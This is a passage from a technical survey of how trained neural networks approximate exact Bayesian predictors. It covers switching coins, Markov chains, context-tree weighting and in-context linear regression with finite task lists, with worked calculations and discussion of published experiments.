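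Partition Tree Weighting, or PTW, adds a prior over switching points. Veness, White and colleagues (2012), in *Partition Tree Weighting*, considered only segmentations that come from repeated halving. With probability 1/2, the whole sequence is one segment. Otherwise it splits in the middle, and each half faces the same choice, down to single flips. Four flips have five possible segmentations under this prior:

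| Segments | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1/2 |
| 1–2, 3–4 | 1/8 |
| 1, 2, 3–4 | 1/8 |
| 1–2, 3, 4 | 1/8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/8 |

The prior leaves out the other three segmentations of four flips, including the one with a single switch after the first flip. For 256 flips, about $2\times10^{45}$ segmentations remain, still far too many to list. The halving makes the sum manageable, because the probability of a sequence of length up to $2^d$ satisfies

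$$\mathrm{PTW}_d(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}(x)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{PTW}_{d-1}(\text{first half})\,\mathrm{PTW}_{d-1}(\text{second half}).$$

For example, take a sequence of four flips that begins with two heads. The formula gives two heads a probability of 22/64 and three heads in a row 15/64, so the forecast for a third head is their ratio, 15/22, or about 0.68. The KT estimator alone would forecast 0.83. PTW's forecast is closer to 1/2 because a switch after the second flip still has probability 0.45 after the two heads, down from a prior of 1/2.

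The second exact algorithm, which Frans Willems published in 1996 and Genewein and colleagues call LIN, averages over all segmentations. A switch can therefore fall before any flip, and it becomes less likely the longer the current segment has lasted. According to Veness and colleagues, LIN's computing time grows with the square of the sequence length, compared with $n\log n$ for PTW. LIN also needs more memory, because it keeps separate counts of heads and tails for every point at which the current segment might have begun, whereas PTW keeps only a stack of about $\log_2 n$ entries.

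The two priors differ most for switches away from the halving points. PTW gives a probability of 1/8 to the segmentation of 256 flips whose only switch comes after flip 128. It has no two-segment segmentation for a single switch after flip 85. Any PTW segmentation that includes this switch has at least nine segments, and the KT estimator restarts in each of them.

### Why size cannot replace memory

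Genewein and colleagues proved that a model without memory cannot learn such a mixture, however large it is. Two coins are enough to see why. Let the bias be 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and let it stay fixed. The first flip is heads with probability 0.5, and so is the second. A memoryless model must treat them as independent, so the best it can do is give two heads a probability of 0.25. The true probability is

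$$\tfrac12(0.2^2)+\tfrac12(0.8^2)=0.34.$$

In general, the probability of two heads exceeds the square of the probability of one head by the variance of the bias, so they are equal only if every coin has the same bias. Each coin's flips are independent once the coin is known, but the first flip is evidence about which coin it is. Adding parameters doesn't help a model that never receives that flip as input. Over 256 flips of these two coins, the best memoryless model's total log loss is almost 49 nats higher than the Bayesian predictor's.

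A network with memory can learn to predict this pair of coins well through ordinary training, even though no prompt could turn a network trained on coins of uniformly random bias into the two-coin predictor. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one two-layer transformer on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 and another on coins of uniformly random bias. On the same test sequences from the two coins, the first network's total log loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the corresponding exact predictors was 2.290 bits.

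### Whether a transformer can average over switching points

A network needs memory to do the averaging, but having memory doesn't show that a particular architecture can do it. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) proved in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* that a transformer can approximate the average in a related problem. Each sequence in that problem contains pairs of inputs and outputs from a noisy linear rule that changes once at an unknown time. Given bounded inputs, a maximum sequence length and any tolerance, they construct a transformer whose prediction stays within that tolerance of the Bayesian average over possible change points.

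The construction translates easily to coins:

1. At every position, an attention head averages over everything so far. Multiplying by the position turns the average into a running total, such as the number of heads up to flip 40.
2. At the position where the network makes its forecast, other attention heads fetch the running total at each candidate change point. Subtracting it from the current total leaves the count since that point.
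3. Later layers turn these counts into a forecast and a posterior weight for each candidate, then compute the weighted average.

For a fixed tolerance, the number of layers stays constant, but the number of attention heads grows with the number of candidate change points. If the bias could change at any position, the construction needs roughly as many heads as there are positions. It therefore shares a limitation with universal approximation theorems, in that a longer sequence may need a larger network. This head count is not a lower bound, since another construction might need fewer.

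Dudley and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style transformers on sequences of 30 pairs, with a change point drawn uniformly between positions 10 and 20. Over 5,000 test sequences with the change at position 12, the average error stayed close to that of the exact Bayesian average. Before the change, the network predicted worse than one given the change point in advance, because its predictions already allowed for a possible change. After the change, the network's error jumped and took several more pairs to come down. Gradient descent seems to have found suitable weights in these experiments, though the existence proof does not show that it will.

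### How close the networks came

Genewein and colleagues trained five kinds of network, including plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, by minimising log loss on sequences of 256 flips. They drew the switching points from the PTW or LIN prior, so the matching algorithm was the exact Bayesian predictor. They trained each kind of network from ten random initialisations and measured its regret on 10,000 test sequences, relative to a predictor that knows every switching point and bias. Subtracting the exact algorithm's regret from the network's gives the network's total amortisation gap.

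*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that the best networks' regret differed from that of exact PTW by only about 0.01 nats over the 256 flips. For comparison, the bounds above allow exact PTW a regret of up to 8.3 nats on a sequence with one switch after flip 128, including 2.1 nats for not knowing the segmentation. The networks' forecasts also moved quickly after a switch, as the exact algorithm's do.

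If the best of ten runs nearly reaches the exact algorithm's regret, some setting of that architecture's weights nearly reproduces the posterior predictive. All ten runs used the same architecture, so when the median run has higher regret, as it did here, the extra regret comes from training rather than from a limit on what the architecture can represent. Someone who trains a single network should expect regret close to the median. On the fixed-bias coins, even the median run almost matched the exact algorithm.

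The plain recurrent network fell short of the exact algorithm. It has memory, so the theorem does not rule out a match, and regret alone can't show whether the architecture or the training caused the gap. One plausible cause is that the network lacks gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the input and the current state, that multiplies part of a network's memory. An LSTM can use gates to keep its counts during a segment and discard them after a switch. A plain recurrent network has to get the same effect from one fixed update rule.

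Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, found that small recurrent networks could predict accurately in several changing environments if they combined gates, connections between units and trained recurrent weights. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, studied a simplified form of attention on regression problems whose target drifts gradually. Adding gates lowered the error by letting the model learn how much to favour recent examples. Neither result explains the shortfall of the networks trained in 2023, but both make a lack of gates a more likely explanation than a lack of size.

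### Switches in unfamiliar places

Genewein and colleagues then tested the trained networks on sequences whose switching points came from other distributions. Networks that fitted their training prior more closely were less robust to this change.

We would expect this from a predictor that closely matches a prior that is wrong for the test data. Suppose a predictor for the 256-flip PTW prior has seen 115 heads in the first 128 flips, spread evenly. The KT estimator would forecast heads at 0.895. PTW lowers its forecast for flip 129 to about 0.76, because a switch at exactly this point is still quite likely under PTW. The lower forecast reduces loss on average if the switches follow PTW, but mostly adds loss if a switch is no more likely at flip 129 than anywhere else. A network that has learned only that switches happen occasionally does worse on PTW sequences, but its loss rises less when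 the switches follow a different pattern.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* notes that models trained on PTW sequences do worse on LIN sequences, and that the exact PTW algorithm does too. Higher regret on LIN sequences is therefore not evidence that a network has stopped being Bayesian. Testing that would require comparing a PTW-trained network with exact PTW on the same sequences, rather than with LIN, which has the advantage of the right prior.

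The shift is also fairly mild in that both priors give every binary sequence nonzero probability. So no test sequence is impossible under the training distribution, though some may be very rare.

### Longer sequences and a different prior

For the second shift, Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on sequences of 256 flips and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. The networks had to forecast at positions they never reached in training, and with PTW the prior also changes.

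PTW's halving starts from the whole sequence. A sequence of 256 flips allows eight rounds of halving, and one of 4,096 allows twelve. Each extra round raises the average number of switches by only one half, so longer sequences have far fewer switches per flip:

| | 256 flips | 4,096 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of halving | 8 | 12 |
| Probability of at least one switch | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average number of switches | 4 | 6 |
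| Probability of a switch after flip 128 | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| Average number of switches in the first 256 flips | 4 | 1/4 |

Lengthening the sequence changes the probability of a switch even at familiar positions. In the longer sequence, a switch can come after flip 128 only if the sequence splits at flip 2,048, then at 1,024, 512, 256 and finally 128. The probability of this is 1/32, but a network that has perfectly learned the prior for the shorter sequence assigns it a probability of 1/2. Its regret can therefore rise before it reaches an unfamiliar position.

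An eight-level tree has no forecast for flip 257, so beyond 256 flips there is no original predictor for the network to match. The exact algorithm can easily avoid this limit by starting with a larger tree. Veness and colleagues showed that each unnecessary level adds at most $\log_2(3/2)$, or about 0.58 bits, to the loss. A twelve-level tree applied to only 256 flips therefore loses at most about 2.3 bits more than an eight-level one.

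LIN is a cleaner test of length because its chance of a switch depends on how long the current segment has lasted, not on the length of the whole sequence. The first 256 flips of a longer sequence therefore have the same distribution as a training sequence. After those flips, the exact predictor is still well defined, but training has not constrained the network's forecasts. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* attributes behaviour beyond the training length to the architecture, since on Markov sources LSTMs degraded gently at four times that length while transformers failed.

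### A network that has never seen a switch

A prior can also rule out switches. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sources that stay the same throughout a sequence, then changed the source midway. Each of the 64 possible symbols stands for a pair of values, and each value in the pair follows its own table of probabilities for what comes next. They changed the source by replacing one or both tables after 256 symbols.

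The exact predictor for the training distribution does not allow for a change in bias. It therefore pools symbols from before and after the change, much as Laplace's rule did with the 120 flips, and adapts slowly. The transformers also adapted slowly, and their regret closely followed the exact predictor's before the change, through the jump and during the long decline that followed.

For the exact predictor, replacing both tables always adds twice as much regret as replacing one. After 1,024 symbols, the expected increase from replacing both was 0.345 bits per symbol, and the transformer's was 0.350. Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that handles the two values separately and in the same way would show the same doubling. The close match in the amount of regret is therefore better evidence than the doubling that the network was still following the Bayesian predictor.

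These test sequences were unlike anything in training, yet the network stayed close to the exact predictor. The high regret after the change came mainly from the prior, which gave no weight to coins whose bias changes. A larger network or longer training on the same distribution would have brought the network closer to the exact predictor, which has the same fault. For the network to adapt quickly, the training sequences would have to include changes in bias.

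## Markov chains: training that stalls on a simpler rule

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol, or on the last $k$ symbols if the chain has order $k$. A chain of order one on the symbols 0 and 1 has two parameters, the probability $p$ that a 1 follows a 0 and the probability $q$ that a 0 follows a 1. In the long run, a fraction $p/(p+q)$ of the symbols are 1s. A coin is the special case $p+q=1$, where the next symbol does not depend on the current one.

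If all training sequences come from one fixed chain, the prior contains a single source and the posterior never changes, so a network can store $p$ and $q$ in its weights and has nothing to infer from context. If each sequence comes from a newly drawn chain, the network has to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself. Transformers can stall on both problems in a similar way, predicting from the overall frequency of each symbol and ignoring which symbol tends to follow which.

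### A fixed chain

Suppose $p=q=0.8$, so that the symbols usually alternate. Half of them are 1s, and a forecast from overall frequencies therefore costs $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ nats per symbol. The exact predictor gives a switch probability 0.8, which costs

$$-0.8\ln 0.8-0.2\ln 0.2\approx 0.500.$$

The difference, 0.193 nats, is the mutual information between neighbouring symbols. Over 1,024 symbols it adds up to about 197 nats.

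Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, studied transformers with one layer and one attention head on chains of this kind. They proved that such a network can represent the exact predictor for every $p$ and $q$. The predictor needs only the current symbol, which a skip connection carries past the attention layer. Networks trained on a chain with $p=0.2$ and $q=0.3$ learned this solution, and attention contributed only about 1% of the signal passed to the next layer.

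With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$, the outcome depended on weight tying. In a network with tied weights, the vector that represents a symbol at the input also scores that symbol at the output, as is common in large language models. The tied networks often learned to forecast a 1 with probability 0.385 at every position, whatever the current symbol was. This probability is the long-run frequency of 1s, and forecasting it gives a log loss about 0.047 nats per symbol higher than the exact forecast does. The result came from the best settings in a search over training options, so a poorly chosen learning rate is an unlikely explanation.

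Makkuva and colleagues proved that with tied weights and $p+q>1$, the loss has a local minimum at which the network follows the frequency rule. Without tying, the same point is a saddle, from which some small changes to the weights lower the loss. In their experiments, untied networks always reached the optimum.

### Why a small random start leads to the wrong rule

In a follow-up, *Local to Global* (2024), Makkuva and colleagues reduced the tied network to a model with two main parameters, after observing that the trained weight matrices had an almost equally simple structure. If $x$ is the current symbol, the reduced model's log odds for a 1 are

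$$e^2(1+2w|w|)\,x+b-\tfrac{e^2}{2},$$

where $e$ is the size of the shared vector, $w$ is a weight in the feed-forward layer, and $b$ is a bias that always takes its best value. The current symbol affects the forecast only through the coefficient $e^2(1+2w|w|)$.

For $p=q=0.8$, the exact log odds are 1.39 after a 0 and −1.39 after a 1, so the coefficient must be −2.77. Since $e^2$ can't be negative, the factor in brackets must be negative, which requires $w<-1/\sqrt2\approx-0.71$. For example, $w=-1$ and $e\approx1.67$ give the exact predictor.

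Training normally starts from small random weights. With $w$ near zero, the factor in brackets is close to 1, and any nonzero $e$ shifts the forecast towards repeating the current symbol. This is wrong for a chain that alternates, so gradient descent shrinks $e$ to zero and leaves only the bias, which gives the frequency rule. Separate input and output vectors would allow a negative product, so gradient descent could lower the loss directly. For a chain with $p=q=0.2$, which tends to repeat symbols, the coefficient should be +2.77, and increasing $e$ lowers the loss from the start.

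Makkuva and colleagues found every stationary point of the reduced model. Apart from the global minima, they all have $e=0$:

| | $w$ above −0.71 | $w$ equal to −0.71 | $w$ below −0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p+q>1$ | local minima | saddle | local maxima |
| $p+q<1$ | local maxima | saddle | local minima |

Bad local minima therefore also exist for chains that tend to repeat, but a small random start does not lead to them. For gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, they proved that such a start leads with high probability to the frequency rule when $p+q>1$ and to the optimum when $p+q<1$. A path that starts with positive $w$ can never cross $w=0$, so it cannot reach the negative values that an alternating chain requires.

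They tested the idea on a full one-layer transformer with $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$. Training from the usual small random weights led to the frequency rule. Training from larger values, including negative weights in part of the feed-forward layer, led to the optimum. Only the initial weights differed, so the stall was a failure of convergence, not realizability.

Adding layers also helped. With two or more, the loss paused at the value for the frequency rule and then fell to the optimum, with or without tying. But depth did not help on a second-order chain that Makkuva and colleagues built by interleaving two independent chains, so that each symbol depends on the one two places back. Transformers of every depth they tried predicted from overall frequencies, even with $p=0.2$ and $q=0.3$. Restricting attention to a window of recent symbols fixed this. A one-layer network learned the chain with windows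 of up to about 50 symbols but not with 100, and deeper networks needed narrower windows. Full attention can imitate a narrow window by giving distant positions almost no weight, so this failure also looks like a problem with training.

### A new chain for every sequence

Now suppose that each sequence comes from a new chain on $m$ symbols. Let $P_{ij}$ be the chain's probability of moving from symbol $i$ to symbol $j$, and let $c_{ij}$ be the number of times $j$ has followed $i$ so far. Leaving aside the first symbol, the chain gives the sequence probability

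$$\prod_i\prod_j P_{ij}^{\,c_{ij}}.$$

The usual prior draws each row of the table $P$ independently and uniformly from all probability distributions on $m$ symbols. The posterior then splits into one factor per row, and averaging $P_{ij}$ over its row's posterior gives

$$P(\text{next}=j\mid \text{current}=i)=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+m},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of observed transitions out of $i$. With two symbols, this is Laplace's rule with separate counts for each current symbol.

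The sequence 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 ends in 0, and a 1 followed each of the three earlier 0s, so the exact forecast for a 1 is $(3+1)/(3+2)=0.8$. The frequency rule forecasts about 0.5 because half of the symbols are 1s.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers on chains with two or three symbols. They drew the first symbol from the chain's long-run distribution, so it carries a little evidence about the chain. The formula does not use this evidence, which matters less as the sequence grows. The networks' final loss was close to that of the exact predictor.

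Training went through three stages. At first the networks gave every symbol about the same probability. The loss then fell quickly and plateaued for a long time near that of a rule that uses only the symbol frequencies in the current sequence. Finally it dropped to near the optimum. Because different forecasts can give similar losses, Edelman and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the networks' forecasts and those of each rule. On the plateau, the networks' forecasts were closest to those of the frequency rule. During the last drop, they moved away from that rule and towards the one based on transition counts.

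### Whether the simpler rule delays the better one

The frequency rule might be a useful step towards learning transition counts, or it might be an obstacle. Edelman and colleagues tested this by training networks on different distributions of chains, from those where the frequency rule is optimal to those where it is no better than a uniform forecast. Networks trained without any useful frequency information learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original distribution.

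This supports the idea that the simpler rule hinders learning of the better one, but the altered training data may have rewarded the better rule more strongly as well as removing the simpler one. With two symbols, frequencies carry no information only if $p=q$. When $p$ is uniform and $q=p$, using the current symbol saves 0.19 nats per symbol on average relative to the frequency rule. When $p$ and $q$ are independent and uniform, it saves only about 0.08.

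A gradient calculation by Edelman and colleagues gives some independent support. Their minimal model has one set of weights for how far back to look and another for matching symbols. When all weights start uniform, the first gradient step moves the matching weights in the right direction, but it shifts the look-back weights mostly towards the current position, which suits the frequency rule. The gradient favours looking one symbol back only after the matching weights have improved. On data without frequency information, the early pull towards the current position is weak.

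The calculation also predicts that the model will temporarily favour looking back three or five symbols as well as one, and Edelman and colleagues found the same odd-numbered pattern in real transformers. The evidence is limited because the calculation replaces log loss with a simpler loss, and because the minimal model spent little or no time on the frequency rule when trained.

### What it takes to count transitions

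A transformer can collect transition counts with two attention layers, in a circuit called an induction head:

1. The first layer copies the preceding symbol into each position. A position holding a 1 after a 0 now stores both.
2. The second layer, at the latest position, attends equally to all positions whose preceding symbol matches the current symbol.
3. Averaging the symbols at those positions gives the fraction of times each symbol came next.

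The attention patterns that Edelman and colleagues observed after training matched this circuit. One-layer networks, which cannot copy before matching, never reached the optimum.

For chains of order $k$, the second layer has to match the last $k$ symbols. An obvious way to allow this is to give the first layer $k$ heads, each copying from a different distance. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) showed that one head per layer is enough if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of $k$, because each layer can double the span of symbols represented at each position.

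They also proved that three layers with one head each are enough for every order, provided the network includes layer normalization, which rescales the vectors inside it. In their construction, a head adds up the vectors of the last $k$ symbols with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, so different contexts give different sums, just as different strings of binary digits give different numbers. After rescaling to equal length, two of these sums have the largest possible dot product exactly when their contexts match. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduced the requirement to two layers with one head each.

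Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, for chains of order three, a one-layer transformer's heads and vector dimensions together must grow almost in proportion to the sequence length. The deeper constructions avoid this growth, but they need numerical precision that increases slowly with length, and their error is of order $1/T$ for sequences of length $T$.

In experiments by Edelman and colleagues, networks with one head per layer failed to use more than one preceding symbol. Rajaraman and colleagues trained standard transformers for longer and found that, with one head per layer, two layers were enough for order-four chains and three were enough for order-eight chains. The earlier networks had no feed-forward layers or layer normalization, so training time may not be the only reason for the difference. A plateau in the loss is therefore weak evidence that an architecture cannot represent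 a better predictor.

### From raw fractions to the posterior predictive

The induction head computes $c_{ij}/N_i$, not $(c_{ij}+1)/(N_i+m)$, so in the example above it would forecast a 1 with certainty after three transitions. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows how attention can supply the missing counts if every sequence begins with a special start marker. The second layer attends to both the marker and the matching positions, and the marker contributes equally to every symbol. If the marker gets $m$ times the attention weight of one matching position, the result is exactly the posterior predictive. With two symbols and three matches, the forecast becomes $(1+3)/(2+3)=0.8$.

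Without a start marker, the trained networks used another kind of smoothing that also gave some weight to positions matching only part of the context. With a start marker, they matched the exact predictor for independently drawn rows. Partial matches help when similar contexts have similar rows, and on such chains the networks combined both methods.

### Chains of unknown order

In the experiments so far, all training sequences came from chains of the same order. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), a transformer trained on a mixture of order-one and order-three chains learned to infer the order from the sequence. It then predicted the next symbol from counts of what had followed the last symbol in order-one sequences, or the last three symbols in order-three sequences. Always using the last three would work in principle for both, but it spreads the evidence over many more contexts.

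In a variable-order chain, the length of the relevant context depends on the symbols in it. A tree specifies which contexts matter, as *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) describes. For example, if the current symbol is 1, the next symbol may come from one coin, whatever came earlier. If the current symbol is 0, the symbol before it may determine which of two other coins is used.

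If the tree is unknown, the exact predictor has to average over all possible trees. There are 26 binary trees of depth at most three, and for depth 24 the number of trees has almost three million digits. Context Tree Weighting, or CTW, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, computes this average exactly. Its prior resembles the one in Partition Tree Weighting. With probability 1/2 a context needs no further detail, and otherwise it splits according to the symbol one step further back. If $x_s$ stands for the symbols that followed context $s$, the recursion is

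$$P_s=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}(x_s)+\tfrac12\,P_{0s}\,P_{1s},$$

where $0s$ and $1s$ extend the context by one earlier symbol. At the maximum depth, only the KT estimate remains. After each new symbol, CTW has to update only the contexts that match the recent past, one for each depth.

Suppose the maximum depth is one and the symbols 1 0 1 0 follow an initial 0. Without a split, the KT estimator gives these four symbols a probability of 3/128. With separate counts after 0 and after 1, the probability is $(3/8)^2=18/128$. The posterior probability that the current symbol matters is therefore 18/21, or 6/7. The forecast for a 1 is 5/6 if it matters and 1/2 if it doesn't, so CTW's forecast is

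$$\tfrac67\cdot\tfrac56+\tfrac17\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{11}{14}\approx0.79.$$

This average includes both the frequency rule and the transition rule, and a network that stalls on either leaves out evidence the other uses.

### A match at length 256 and a failure at 1,024

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on binary variable-order Markov chains with trees of depth up to 24 and, in separate experiments, on the outputs of random programs. They used five architectures, each in three sizes. Every network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences of 256 symbols, or 64 million sequences in total.

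On 6,000 new sequences of the same length, the largest transformer's average regret matched that of CTW, and on an example sequence their forecasts were almost identical. The largest LSTM came close. Within each architecture, larger networks did better. Plain recurrent networks did badly, as did those with an added memory tape, even though the tape gave them more ways to store counts. Grau-Moya and colleagues suspect that these networks didn't learn to use the tape during training.

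The largest transformer's result is strong evidence for realizability and convergence at this length. Unlike the predictor for a fixed chain, CTW combines an enormous number of hypotheses, and no simple rule based on frequencies would match its regret.

On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs did best. The transformers were near the optimum for the first 256 symbols and failed only beyond the length they had trained on. CTW remains the exact predictor at every position because the prior, as with LIN but unlike Partition Tree Weighting, does not change with sequence length.

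The LSTMs probably do better because they apply the same update at every step, so a counting rule learned on short sequences can still work on longer ones. On longer sequences, a transformer has to handle positions it did not see in training and spread its attention over more symbols. The experiment does not separate these two difficulties.

### Neighbours on a grid

Two papers from October 2026 tested whether transformers could match exact predictors when the relevant context was harder to find. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used cellular automata, grids of cells that all update at once, where each cell's next state depends on the current states of its neighbours. Every sequence followed a new random rule. The network read the grid row by row as a single stream of symbols, so on a two-dimensional grid, the cells directly above and below a given cell were far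 from it in the stream.

The exact predictor is again a matter of counting. If the neighbours are in configuration $c$, and that configuration has occurred $n_c$ times, the probability of state $y$ is

$$\frac{n_{c,y}+\alpha}{n_c+V\alpha},$$

where $n_{c,y}$ is the number of times $y$ followed, $V$ is the number of states and α is set by the prior. With α equal to 1, this is the formula for Markov chains with configurations in place of symbols.

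Kazemian and colleagues proved that two layers can approximate this predictor as closely as desired for configurations that have already occurred. The first layer gathers the scattered neighbours, and the second finds earlier cells with the same configuration. Trained two-layer networks came within 0.005 nats of the exact predictor on random rules they had never seen, and their attention patterns matched the construction. The networks learned the layout of the grid from the training sequences, since they were not told which positions in the stream were neighbours.

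### Structure that changes with every sequence

Feder and Urbanke made the structure itself part of what the network had to infer. Each symbol stood for a pair of values that followed independent Markov chains, as in their experiments with sources that change midway. When every sequence used the same code to link symbols to pairs, two-layer transformers came fairly close to the exact predictor, with a largest gap of 0.124 bits per symbol. Four-layer transformers trained on the same number of sequences reduced the largest gap to less than 0.05.

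They then randomly relabelled the symbols at test time without giving either predictor the new labelling. Both kept decoding the symbols with the old one. For one group of sources, the exact predictor's regret after 1,024 symbols was 2.299 bits per symbol, and the two-layer transformer's was 2.309. Nearly all of this regret came from a prior that did not include the test source, and the network made the same error as the exact predictor.

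In a harder version, the code was different in every training sequence. There were 16 symbols, and the network had to work out from each sequence which of them shared a value. Feder and Urbanke compared the transformers with the exact predictor and with a simpler Bayesian predictor that treats the symbols as an ordinary Markov chain with 16 unrelated rows:

| Predictor | Regret after 1,024 symbols (bits per symbol) |
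|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Simpler Bayesian predictor | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Exact predictor | 0.038 |

The two-layer networks did slightly worse than a predictor that ignores the pairs, so their regret resembles that of a network stalled on a simpler rule. The eight-layer networks almost closed the gap, but they also trained on four times as many sequences, so this comparison alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from depth.

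## Linear regression with a limited list of training tasks

When every training sequence comes from a newly drawn task, memorising old tasks does not lower the loss. If the tasks instead come from a fixed list, the Bayesian predictor for the training data is specialised to that list and can do badly on any other task. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether transformers become this predictor. Transformers trained on short lists did, while those trained on long lists ended up close to a different Bayesian predictor, which had a higher training loss but did much better on new tasks.

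### The tasks and the loss

Each task is a linear rule, $y=w\cdot x+\varepsilon$, where $w$ and $x$ each have eight components and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 0.25. Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew a list of $M$ vectors $w$ from a standard Gaussian distribution. For each training sequence, they picked a vector from the list at random and used it to generate noisy outputs for 16 new inputs. The transformer predicted each output from its input and the earlier input-output pairs in the sequence.

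Only the tasks repeated, since the inputs and noise were new each time. A finite dataset changing the minimiser therefore can't explain the result. The task distribution put weight $1/M$ on each vector in the list.

The loss was squared error instead of log loss. Let $S$ be the context, meaning the earlier pairs and the new input. A prediction $a$ then has expected squared error

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-y)^2\mid S]=\big(a-\mathbb{E}[y\mid S]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(y\mid S).$$

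The variance does not depend on the prediction $a$, so the mean of the posterior predictive minimizes expected squared error. Squared error is equivalent to log loss for a network that outputs a Gaussian forecast with fixed variance, so training adjusts only the mean of the forecast, not its spread or shape.

### One predictor for the list, another for all Gaussian rules

If the prior is the list, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the listed vectors:

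$$\hat w_{\text{list}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\,(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete estimator. A vector that fits the earlier pairs well gets most of the weight.

If the prior is the Gaussian distribution that produced the list, the posterior mean is ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull towards zero:

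$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

The rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs, and $y$ holds their outputs. The formula does not involve the list at all.

The discrete estimate and ridge regression can differ widely, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the list contains only the slopes +1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the one example so far is $x=1$, $y=0.5$. The prediction errors are 0.5 for slope +1 and 1.5 for slope −1, so the slopes' weights are proportional to $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-4.5}$. Slope +1 has posterior probability 0.982, and the discrete estimate is $0.982-0.018\approx0.96$. Ridge regression gives $0.5/(1+0.25)=0.4$.

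Given this example, the expected squared error in the slope depends on where the true slope came from:

| Estimate | Slope from the list | Slope from the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete estimator, 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Ridge regression, 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

More data does not correct the discrete estimator on a new task. If 15 further examples also have $x=1$ and $y=0.5$, ridge regression moves to a sensible 0.49, while the discrete estimate becomes almost 1.

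As the list gets longer, the two predictors become more alike, because the listed vectors approximate the Gaussian distribution more closely. The theorem therefore predicts some movement towards ridge regression as $M$ increases. The question is whether the network moves at a smaller $M$ than the discrete estimator does.

### Where the networks left the list behind

The main network was a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers. With up to about 64 ($2^6$) training tasks, its error on those tasks closely tracked that of the discrete estimator, and it did badly on new tasks. The theorem predicts both the match and the poor performance outside the prior.

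When the list had more than 64 tasks, the network's error on listed tasks exceeded that of the discrete estimator, which has the lowest possible error on those tasks. On new tasks, the network did much better than the discrete estimator and moved closer to ridge regression as the list grew.

Raventós and colleagues then trained on batches two and four times as large, which increased the number of sequences per task. If the network were converging to the minimiser, more training should bring it closer to the discrete estimator at every list length. This happened only below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Above the threshold, more training moved the network closer to ridge regression, on both listed and new tasks. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

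At this point, each listed task still appeared often in training. A standard run used 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each of $2^{15}$ tasks. The discrete estimator was also still clearly worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the list did not yet approximate the Gaussian well.

A rough calculation in nats leads to the same conclusion. The regret of the Bayesian mixture over $2^{15}$ equally likely tasks is at most $\ln 2^{15}\approx10.4$ nats. The Bayesian predictor with the Gaussian prior must estimate eight real numbers, and its expected regret over 16 examples is about 15 nats. If a network's full forecasts were scored by log loss and matched those of the Gaussian predictor, its expected loss would therefore be about 5 nats per sequence higher than that of a predictor that used the list.

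Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had learned an imprecise version of the list. They replaced each listed vector with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. With $2^{13}$ or more training tasks, the network still beat this blurred estimator.

The threshold was similar when the listed vectors came from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. When Raventós and colleagues raised the dimension from 8 to 16 and then to 32, using a larger network, the threshold only about doubled each time. The number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension, so the network's success on new tasks did not depend on having trained on a task close to each new one.

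### Whether the networks had simply not finished training

Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation on a smaller, four-layer network, whose threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. They trained it on up to eight times as many sequences, and the threshold did not change.

They also recorded when each small network was closest to ridge regression. With short lists, the network approached ridge regression early in training, then moved away from it towards the discrete estimator. The turning point came later for longer lists, in proportion to about $M^{0.47}$. Above $2^{10}$ tasks, the distance to ridge regression kept falling until training ended, well past the turning point extrapolated from shorter lists. But the learning rate fell to zero by the end of each run, so the last steps could change the network only slightly.

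In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied the temporary approach to ridge regression in more detail. They trained two-layer transformers for 150,000 steps on a similar problem with half the noise variance. With 128 tasks, the error on new tasks was lowest after about 14,700 steps and then rose to that of the discrete estimator. Networks with 362 or more tasks reached ridge regression and stayed there. Those with 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two estimators, with their loss still falling very slowly.

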